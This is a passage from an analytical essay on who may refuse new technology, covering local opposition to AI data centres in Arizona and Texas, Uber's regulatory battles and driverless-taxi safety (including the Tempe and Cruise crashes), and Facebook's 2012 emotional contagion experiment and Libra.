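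Residents objected to the demand for water and electricity, and to how little they had been told. On 6 August 2025 the mayor and council voted unanimously to end negotiations. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) links the project to Amazon and quotes Nikki Lee, the member for the ward concerned, saying it had "got off on the wrong foot". Another member objected to what the computers would do as well as to the water they would use. She told the meeting, "I'm not anti-tech, I'm anti-extraction", and the Arizona Daily Star quotes her saying that data centres serve "private profit and government surveillance".

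Lee soon warned that someone could still build the project elsewhere in the region (Tucson Spotlight, *Project Blue not dead yet, Tucson officials warn*). But the county completed the sale on Christmas Eve without the annexation, and by April 2026 contractors were clearing the original site. A judge rejected opponents' claim that the county had tried to hide the rezoning, according to KGUN 9's *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction*. Kunichoff (2026) reports in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that Beale still aimed to finish in 2028 and that similar plans were spreading across southern Arizona.

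The refusal did change the design. Under a new agreement with the county, Beale must cool the computers with air and a closed loop of recirculated water. The Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site* reports that the company expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet of water a year, about as much as two or three restaurants, though its permits allow 96.5. The expected use is probably much less than water cooling would have needed. However, the water will come from wells, whereas the city had planned to supply treated wastewater in the long term. Air cooling also often uses more electricity.

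The city kept resisting. In spring 2026 it revoked a contractor's water meter after discovering that the contractor was using city water to control dust at the site. The county then cited the contractor for failing to control dust. The contractor blamed the loss of the meter, and Beale paused the work while the contractor looked for another water supply.

### Marana approves the same developer

In January 2026 Beale won permission for another data centre in Marana, a town north-west of Tucson. ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward* describes a packed council chamber and hours of public comment. Opponents asked who would pay if electricity bills rose, while supporters in orange safety vests spoke about construction jobs. The council then voted unanimously to rezone about 600 acres. One member, Herb Kai, whose family owned part of the land, was absent, possibly because of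 this conflict of interest.

The mayor, Jon Post, said, "Marana cannot be the community that ignores opportunities." Sue Ritz, an opponent, wanted a referendum, which would have shown whether the crowd in the chamber spoke for the town, as the meeting could not. Still, the councillors had legal authority, they heard the objections in public, and residents could vote them out. But the town was also deciding partly for neighbouring communities, which share its power supply, and that weakens the council's claim to decide.

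### What Texas paused

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection through the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. He said that no project could move forward until the audit was complete, a halt on a scale that no town could impose. Abbott had previously welcomed the AI industry, but companies were now asking to connect far more equipment than the grid could supply. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts the requests at over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record peak demand, with data centres making up about 90%.

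The audit covers each project's tax breaks, power supply, water use, ownership and effects on neighbours. ERCOT had already planned to audit some of the projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). In September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits (National Law Review, 2026, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*).

| | Grid pause | Permit pause |
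|---|---|---|
| Began | 3 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| Agency | ERCOT | Texas Commission on Environmental Quality |
| What stopped | The first group study of large power users, and approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more | Permits for data centres |
| Position in late November | No public sign that it had ended | Over; the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November |

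The grid pause was narrower than Abbott's announcement suggested. *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026) reports that it did not ban construction, automatically affect existing sites or cover projects outside ERCOT's grid. Many of the requests were speculative. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT gave 204 projects (66.4 gigawatts) conditional places in its top tier and excluded 373 projects (302.2 gigawatts) from its first study.

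Texas resumed issuing data-centre permits before the audit's findings, due on 10 December, were published. SpaceX soon obtained an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. But FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium until legislators could write stricter rules.

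Abbott's main concern was the grid, and his order did not require a town's consent. Texas towns that had adopted their own moratoriums were already facing lawsuits, according to GovTech.

### Counting blocked and delayed projects

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks local opposition and sells reports about it. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. For April to June, the firm counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). If no project appears in both quarters, the total for the half-year is about 120 projects worth $198 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833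 in early 2026.

These totals combine projects that will never be built with projects that will open a few months late. Only buyers of the full report can check them project by project. Delays also have causes other than local opposition. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 could be late, partly because of power shortages and permits. It also attributes the Forum's $98 billion figure to one quarter of 2025, although the Forum's article reads as if the figure covered the whole year.

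A refusal may also be temporary. Project Blue, for example, would have counted as blocked in August 2025 but not by the following spring. The figures are good evidence that opposition has become common and expensive, but they don't reliably measure how much computing capacity it has prevented.

### Can a local refusal hold?

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. Some acted before any developer had applied, such as Independence County, Arkansas, which adopted a moratorium until 2031 because it was short of water (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). In Florida, Palm Beach County rejected a 600-megawatt project in July and later voted 6–0 for a one-year halt on large data centres, according to *'Maybe Trump’s Neighbors Know Something He Doesn’t'* on the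 progressive news site Common Dreams.

The law limits such refusals. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) warns that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court, because data centres are a legal use of land. Courts can also overturn a permit decision based on speculation or unsupported complaints. A board that wants its refusal upheld therefore has good reason to cite concerns such as noise and effects on wells, whatever its members think of AI. Tucson had more freedom because it was declining to annex land and supply water, much as Alameda could decline to host the cloud-brightening trial on its own property.

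So far state and federal governments have done more to encourage or discourage data centres than to overrule towns. President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to speed up their own permits. He later condemned New York's statewide moratorium (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*), but that did not lift it. *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026) describes an industry meeting in November 2026 at which an AT&T executive was still asking for federal rules that would override conflicting state ones, while a Commerce Department adviser suggested guidance that states could ignore. State legislatures have overridden local rules to get housing built, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to do the same here because data centres are so unpopular.

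In Massachusetts, an order by Governor Maura Healey requires data-centre developers to agree a package of benefits with the local community before applying for state approvals. The state may lose little investment as a result, because its electricity prices are the third highest in the country and already deter developers, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Will Mass. Take a Pass on Data Centers?*.

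Developers can also look for a more willing town. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in Hermantown, across the border in Minnesota, where Superior's council has no authority. Data centres are harder to hide than the basement laboratories a Cambridge councillor once feared, but a company with several possible sites needs approval for only one of them.

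### A check on buildings or on AI?

Neighbours can bargain over anything that happens on or near the site, such as cooling, noise, water and who pays for new power lines. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the human-rights institute IHRB, recommends community benefit agreements, which turn a developer's promises into enforceable commitments. It acknowledges that these work best where a community already has bargaining power.

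IHRB also argues that disputes over data centres and unease about the most capable models reflect the same failure of governance, because in both cases the people affected have little influence. That description is fair, but the two problems need different remedies. Even if Marana won cheap electricity, a silent cooling system and a new park, its residents would still face the same risks from AI as everyone else. They might be less inclined to object once the town depended on the data centre's tax revenue.

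Local refusal is a legitimate check on harms that fall mainly on local people, but it is a haphazard check on AI. If enough towns refused, computing capacity would grow more slowly and companies might train fewer large models. Companies would choose which work to cut, though, and nobody would have decided that AI should slow down. A town also has no better claim than a company to make that decision for the country. In a poll that Common Dreams cites, 75% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, but that figure does not show how many would object to the same computers somewhere else.

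### The firms' case for national need

The best argument for the firms is that the benefits of AI spread across the country, while the noise and construction traffic affect only the area around each data centre. Every town then has a reason to refuse one, even if all towns would be better off if some were built. At Davos, Nadella and Laurence Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, both treated cheap power and strong grids as conditions for competing in AI. Some neighbours agree, including Raymond Brown, who lives near Project Blue and told KGUN 9 that the data centre was "something that this country needs".

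Companies also say that critics exaggerate the harm to local people. Microsoft says its new data centre design uses as little water as a restaurant. The utility Entergy claims that Meta's payments for one Louisiana project will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Regulators should check these figures, which come from the companies themselves, but they suggest that a data centre need not make its neighbours poorer.

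National need is a good reason to build data centres somewhere, but it does not show that a particular site is needed, and a developer that stands to profit is a poor judge of whether it is. Tax revenue does not guarantee local consent either. Loudoun County, Virginia, expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centres, yet its board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

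If the need for data centres is national, Congress should be the one to say so. It could set standards for sites, make companies pay for the grid and compensate towns that accept data centres. A bill that would make data centres pay the full cost of the transmission upgrades they need cleared a procedural vote in the Senate on 9 November 2026. Such a national law would determine only where the computers go and who pays for them, unless Congress also regulated what companies do with them.

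## Uber and driverless taxis: public roads as a test site

Data-centre developers need permission before they build, but Uber, whose product was a smartphone app, could start carrying passengers and argue about permits later. Companies then began testing driverless cars on the same streets, where a mistake could kill people who had never used the app.

### Growing too big to ban

When Uber began in 2009, most large cities limited the number of taxis, and many fixed their fares. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) calls Uber a "regulatory entrepreneur", meaning that changing the law was part of its business plan. Uber would open in a city and claim that the taxi rules did not cover an app. If officials ordered it to stop, it often carried on. It also cut fares, sometimes paying part of the cost itself, to quickly gain so many customers that banning it would be risky for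 politicians.

In 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit Uber's growth, the company asked those customers for help. It added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait and sent them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped his plan.

Uber treated employment law differently, classing its drivers as independent contractors, which spared it many of the costs of employing them. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) calls this regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business to exploit gaps or differences between laws. Firms can also do it by moving abroad, as when the owners of Kazaa, a music-sharing service, sold it to a company in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law.

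Such legal gaps are common, so Pollman asks why technology firms don't exploit more of them. One limit is the social licence, an idea the mining industry had made familiar. If a firm dodges the law too openly, the public may turn against it, and customers, courts and regulators may become less forgiving. Another limit is what she calls bundling, which means that a firm can't choose one of a place's laws without accepting the others. A company that wants California's engineers and investors, for example, has to accept its taxes too. She adds that some laws leave no useful gap, so a firm that dislikes them has to get them changed, as Uber did with taxi rules.

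### Portland gives way and London refuses

Uber opened in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit, and the city sued. City inspectors tried to hail cars to gather evidence, but drivers kept cancelling. The *New York Times* revealed in 2017 that Uber had caused the cancellations with software called Greyball, which identified officials and denied them rides. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that the company had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to officials, and refused 29 requests from inspectors.

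The lawsuit led Uber to stop after about two weeks, but Portland let it back in April 2015 for a trial period and adopted permanent rules that December. In return, the rules let inspectors check drivers and vehicles, and the trial's terms forbade companies to block officials from their apps. But the city chose not to penalize Uber when it learned how the company had deceived it, according to Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017).

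Neither of Pollman's limits had much effect in Portland. The public could not punish a deception it did not know about, and Pollman acknowledges this weakness of the social licence. Uber also did not need Portland badly enough to wait for permission.

London was harder for Uber to give up because it was the company's most valuable European market. Uber needed Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, to renew its licence there. In September 2017 TfL refused, finding that the company was not "fit and proper" to hold one. In its *Licensing decision on Uber London Limited*, TfL objected to how Uber reported serious crimes, how it obtained drivers' medical certificates and background checks, and how it had explained Greyball, software that had brought it no penalty in Portland.

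Pollman says Uber lost its social licence in London and then, "like a domino", its legal one. Uber had faced a boycott and an engineer's account of sexual harassment that year. But hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition to keep it, and the mayor, Sadiq Khan, replied the next day in *Mayor responds to Uber petition* (2017) that TfL had decided independently. The refusal is better evidence for the power of an expiring licence than for that of public opinion. Because its London licence was expiring, Uber had to show that it deserved to continue, whereas Portland had to go to court to stop it.

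Bundling better explains Uber's response. Uber could not replace London's passengers by operating elsewhere, so its new chief executive apologised and the company changed its management. By the time of its appeal in June 2018, Uber accepted that the refusal had been justified, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), an account from the barristers who represented TfL. The magistrate granted Uber a 15-month licence with strict conditions, instead of the usual five-year licence.

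TfL again refused Uber a licence in November 2019. Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) heard that 24 people had fraudulently used other drivers' accounts, giving 14,788 rides to passengers who could not know who was driving them. Francis Taylor Building's *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020) reports that Uber won its second appeal after showing that it had improved. For example, its breaches of the regulations had fallen from 55 in one quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020. Its current licence runs until March 2027, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator’s licence until March 2027* (2024).

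Londoners never lost the service, because the law let Uber operate while it appealed. The refusals still gave TfL a way to demand changes. Mayor of London (2018) claimed that the refusals had forced Uber to overhaul its operations. Khan had an interest in saying so, but the chair of Uber's London board conceded in court that some changes were reactions to the regulator. Uber had grown too big to ban, but even New York recovered some control in 2018, when its council capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set minimum pay for drivers.

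### Arizona's invitation

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. Uber argued that it did not need a permit because a person sat behind each wheel. After California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, Uber took them by lorry to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads".

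Uber's testing in Arizona was regulatory arbitrage, encouraged by Governor Doug Ducey. He had signed an order in 2015 telling state agencies to support testing, and the state required no special permit or safety plan. *The Guardian* later obtained emails showing that Uber had already begun testing around Phoenix in August 2016. The governor's office knew about the tests, but nobody had told the public.

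On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reported in November 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

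When the system finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay to prevent sudden braking at false alarms. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking for periods when Uber's software was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also faulted Uber. People watching a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had made this more dangerous by cutting the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier. Managers could review video of their operators but rarely did. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. It recommended that the state require developers to explain how they would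 manage inattentive operators, and that it have experts review their plans.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash and called the crash "an unquestionable failure". Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, who had the least control over the design of the experiment, was the only person charged. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

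### California's two permits

California was stricter, but the power to refuse still lay with state agencies. A company needed a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which judged whether its cars were safe enough to drive themselves. To carry paying passengers, it also needed one from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose members the governor appoints. San Francisco, where most of the cars were, could submit comments to both agencies but could not veto their decisions.

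By 2023 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, then mostly owned by General Motors, wanted to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's transport officials and fire department objected. Driverless cars had stopped in traffic, driven into emergency scenes and blocked fire engines. The fire department had recorded 55 such incidents that year by early August, and its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the cars were "not ready for prime time".

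On 10 August the CPUC voted three to one to allow the expansion. John Reynolds, who voted in favour and had previously been a lawyer at Cruise, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed in their potential to make roads safer. The commission had legal authority to approve the expansion, but it did so before it could answer the most important question about it, which reverses the burden of proof in an ordinary system of prior approval.

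A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing Fifth Street and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, misclassified the collision and tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet and left her seriously injured.

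### What Cruise left out

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that the agency learned about the dragging only later, from another agency. Cruise at first insisted it had shown the whole recording.

A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video to several agencies, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it, hoping the video would "speak for itself". More than 100 people at the company already knew. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and found no plan to deceive them, though the firm was not fully independent because Cruise was paying it. Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, and in 2024 it admitted to prosecutors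 that it had filed a false report.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended the company's passenger permit the same day. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024.

State and federal fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a company that had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. As in London, the regulator's power came from its ability to withdraw permission, but it could use that power properly only if the company told it the truth.

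### Where driverless taxis run in late 2026

Waymo kept expanding after Cruise collapsed. By September 2026 it had more than 4,000 vehicles operating in 14 American cities (RTTNews, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*, 2026). Tesla was offering driverless rides in several cities in Texas and Florida. In October Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). It then added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). It also plans to launch in London and Munich.

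Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 but is still involved in driverless taxis. In Atlanta and Austin, passengers could hail Waymo's cars only through Uber's app, according to WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026).

### Are the cars safer than people?

The most useful evidence comes from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers every mile Waymo's cars had driven without a human operator up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It compares their crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police records, and adjusts the human figures for unreported injuries and for the particular streets where Waymo drives.

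In a peer-reviewed study, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The second figure is much less certain because such crashes are rare. Waymo paid for the study and employed its authors.

This is still good evidence. American companies have to report these crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the data. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached a similar result by a different method. It counted two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles, and would have expected about 26 from human drivers over the same distance.

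It is harder to know whether the cars kill fewer people. Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show that it was at least as safe as people:

miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ human deaths per mile

Here ln is the natural logarithm. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so for 95% confidence the answer is 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Waymo claimed more than 200 million by February 2026, according to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026), and may have passed 275 million since. But people have died in crashes involving its cars, and researchers have to decide how to count such deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding human driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including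 an empty Waymo, and killed a man.

Waymo's safety record also does not establish that other companies' cars are safe. In April 2023 Cruise claimed that its vehicles had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. That may have been true, but nobody could have predicted from it that a Cruise car would try to pull over with a woman underneath it.

### Who speaks for the people on the road?

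When Waymo came to Dallas and Orlando, SVDaily quoted both cities' mayors welcoming it. Neither mayor could have kept it out, since Texas and Florida do not let cities ban driverless cars. In late 2025 Austin's school district counted about 20 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and asked the company to stay off the roads while children were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo recalled its software to fix the fault but refused to stay off the roads at those times. A newer Texas law requires companies to get authorisation from the state, which the state can suspend.

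In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission still decide whether driverless taxis may operate. A bill in 2024 would have given cities more control, but its sponsor withdrew it. In 2025, after a Waymo killed a popular neighbourhood cat, a San Francisco supervisor called for a state law that would let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless taxis. Cities have some power because many of them own their airports and can set terms for picking up passengers there.

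States have a reasonable case for keeping the decision. Roads cross city boundaries, and a car that had to follow different technical rules in each suburb would be hard to build or use. Local politicians may also care more about protecting taxi drivers than pedestrians. If every city had a veto, a technology that saved lives might spread slowly because a few councils misjudged it, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

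But a state agency can easily overlook a problem that is obvious to a fire crew. Most of the people exposed to a driverless taxi live or work near the streets where it drives, so the all-affected principle gives their city a strong claim to be heard. A sensible division of authority would let the state decide whether the software can drive, let cities control where and when the cars operate, and give the companies a right of appeal. Austin's schools could then have kept the cars away from buses until Waymo had fixed the problem.

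In Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can permit a driverless taxi service only if the local licensing authority consents. Waymo therefore needs consent in London from TfL, the licensing authority that twice refused Uber a licence.

### Does a good record justify the trial?

Even Waymo began testing without first asking permission. It started in 2009 as a secret project inside Google, and by the time the company announced it in October 2010, its cars had driven 140,000 miles on California's roads, with people ready to take the wheel. California did not pass a law on testing such cars until 2012. If the cars now prevent most of the injuries that human drivers would have caused, Google may seem to have been right not to wait.

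This argument has some merit. Motor vehicles kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States, so delay also leads to deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), also at RAND, argued in *The Enemy of Good* that releasing driverless cars when they were only 10% safer than the average driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Pedestrians would benefit even if they never took a taxi, which helps the trials pass Hansson's test of a fair exchange of risks.

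However, the RAND argument applies to cars that are already safer than people, and nobody knew in 2010 or 2018 whether driverless cars were. A decision to run a trial has to be judged on what the company knew at the time and how it protected the people exposed. Google's early precautions were a better defence of its trials than its results 15 years later. Uber's test in Tempe would have been reckless even if the car had not killed Herzberg.

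A good record is a strong reason to let a company continue, and perhaps expand. It does not excuse the company for never seeking permission, because the people on the road had to bear the risk before anyone knew how the trial would turn out. If it did, every developer who was confident of success, rightly or wrongly, would have a reason not to ask.

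## Facebook: an unreviewed experiment on users and a currency that regulators stopped

In January 2012 Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 of its users, who had no way of knowing about it until the results appeared more than two years later. No regulator announced a penalty. In June 2019 the company unveiled a digital currency called Libra, but officials stopped the project before anyone could use the currency, although no law specifically banned it.

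### A week with fewer happy posts

Facebook's News Feed shows users a selection of their friends' posts, because friends usually write more than anyone could read. Adam Kramer, a researcher at Facebook, worked with Jeffrey Hancock and Jamie Guillory of Cornell University to find out whether moods spread through it. In the laboratory, psychologists had seen people catch each other's moods, which they call emotional contagion. Some suspected that seeing other people's happiness online might instead make users feel worse.

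*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook randomly selected people who used the site in English. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. For one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed each time the user opened it. For another group, Facebook left out negative posts in the same way. The hidden posts stayed on the friends' own pages, and private messages arrived as usual.

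Each experimental group had its own control group. Positive posts made up 46.8% of the total, so hiding 10% of them removed 4.68% of a user's feed. Facebook hid the same share of posts, chosen at random, from control users. The researchers then measured the percentages of positive and negative words in what people posted during the week.

| Posts withheld | Change in positive words (percentage points) | Change in negative words (percentage points) |
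|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

Moods seemed to spread, but only slightly. People who posted wrote about 200 words each on average, so withholding positive posts led to about one fewer positive word for every five people. Researchers often measure the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by how much individuals vary, and by convention they call 0.2 small. The largest effect here was 0.02. Withholding positive posts also made people write about 3% less, which might matter more to an advertising company.

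Counting words is also a crude way to measure moods. A program that looks for single words can count "not happy" as positive. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes a critic named Grohol, who thought the researchers trusted their tools too much. The averages can't show whether a few vulnerable people reacted strongly, and the paper mentions no attempt to exclude people with depression.

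Kramer and his colleagues argued that even a very small effect mattered, because across Facebook it would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They also noted the link between emotions and physical health. But if the effect could matter for public health, that was a good reason to seek independent review before trying to make people sadder.

### Ethics boards and the gap for companies

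American rules on human research would normally have required this. In 1991 the US health department and 15 other agencies adopted shared rules, known as the Common Rule. Its main requirements are that an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, examines the research, that the subjects give informed consent, and that the institution promises in writing to comply (Federal Register, 2024).

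The Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates (Social Security Administration, *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*). It did not bind Facebook because the company took no federal research money and wasn't seeking approval for a drug or medical device (Relias Media, *Special Report*).

Officials knew about this gap. President Clinton and a committee that investigated Cold War radiation experiments wanted the rule to cover all research on people. But *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* describes a consensus that such broad coverage would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially because most of the extra studies would carry little risk. When the agencies revised the rule in 2017, they again left out clinical trials without federal funding (Federal Register, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017).

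Cornell's ethics board decided that it did not need to review the project. Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock saw only the results, so the board concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research. Yet the paper credits all three researchers with designing the experiment. Laura Nelson, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told VentureBeat that anyone who helped design it was partly responsible for how Facebook collected the data.

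Accounts conflict over what the researchers told the journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (Grimmelmann, 2014) reproduces emails in which Susan Fiske, the paper's editor, said the researchers had reported that Cornell's board approved the study. The journal's later notice quotes the researchers as saying that the board had found the project outside its programme. The journal's policy required a board's approval and confirmation that every participant had consented.

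The paper claimed that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. But the policy in force at the time did not mention research, according to *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. Facebook added the word "research" four months after the experiment. Even if the policy had mentioned research, few people would have thought that accepting it meant agreeing to an attempt to alter their mood.

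In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) but did not retract the paper. He accepted that the Common Rule did not apply to Facebook, but was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

A review board might well have approved the experiment. The Common Rule lets boards waive consent for low-risk research that couldn't practicably be done if people knew about it, and boards can ask researchers to tell the subjects afterwards. A board could also have asked whether to exclude teenagers or people who had recently posted about suicide, but nobody outside the company had the chance to ask.

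### Inquiries without a penalty

EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, that Facebook had "purposefully messed with people's minds". It also argued that Facebook had broken a privacy settlement with the commission, although the settlement took effect six months after the experiment. Britain's data regulator opened an inquiry with its Irish and French counterparts, as Kirka and Liedtke reported for the Associated Press. None of these authorities announced a penalty over the experiment.

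Two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, told Maryland's attorney general that Facebook had broken federal law and a Maryland law that extends the federal protections to all human research in the state (University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*). Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* replied that, on this reading, many businesses would risk breaking the law whenever they tested a change. Maryland did not bring a case against Facebook.

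Facebook apologised in October 2014, whereas that summer its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, had apologised only for communicating poorly (The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014)). The company also announced new research guidelines and a review panel made up of its own staff. This was an improvement, but Facebook was still regulating itself, because it chose the panel and could ignore it.

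### The case for experimenting on users

Technology firms constantly run "A/B tests", showing two versions of a page to different users and keeping the one that works better. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks people judge such tests unfairly, a mistake she calls the "A/B illusion" (Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*). People complain that they are guinea pigs when a company compares version A with version B, but hardly anyone objects when it gives everybody version A without testing it.

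In *Please experiment on us*, Collins quotes Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris, who argue that companies experiment on people without consent whenever they launch something whose effects they don't know. When Facebook began, it changed how people share their feelings, and nobody knew how that would affect their moods. In 2019 Meyer, Chabris and colleagues reported 16 studies in which people often disapproved of experiments comparing two policies even when they found both policies acceptable.

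This is a strong defence of testing, and it fits van de Poel's definition of a technological experiment. It is a weaker defence of this particular test, which hid cheerful posts to see whether people became gloomier. Comparing two designs that might both help users is easier to justify. And if launching the News Feed was also an experiment without consent, perhaps Facebook should have faced more scrutiny over the launch instead of less over the test.

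Meyer and 32 other ethicists also warned in *Nature* that penalising Facebook for publishing its findings would help nobody. Companies might keep their results secret, as some geoengineers have done with their balloons. This is a good reason for rules that treat published and unpublished tests alike. In 2013 the legal scholar Ryan Calo had already proposed "consumer subject review boards" inside companies, which could quickly approve routine tests and look harder at those meant to influence people. Such boards would need some independence to avoid the weakness of Facebook's panel. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, still saw serious legal and ethical problems in scientific experiments without consent or institutional oversight.

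### How Libra would have worked

With Libra, a worker in Texas could have sent $200 to her mother in Mexico by buying coins in a Facebook app and sending them by phone. Her mother could then have spent the coins or exchanged them for pesos. Libra was designed as a stablecoin, meaning a coin backed by reserves to keep its value fairly steady. The Libra Association in Geneva would have put the $200 into bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies. Facebook had 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe, according to Ledger Insights' *David Marcus alleges Janet Yellen nixed Libra/Diem stablecoin*.

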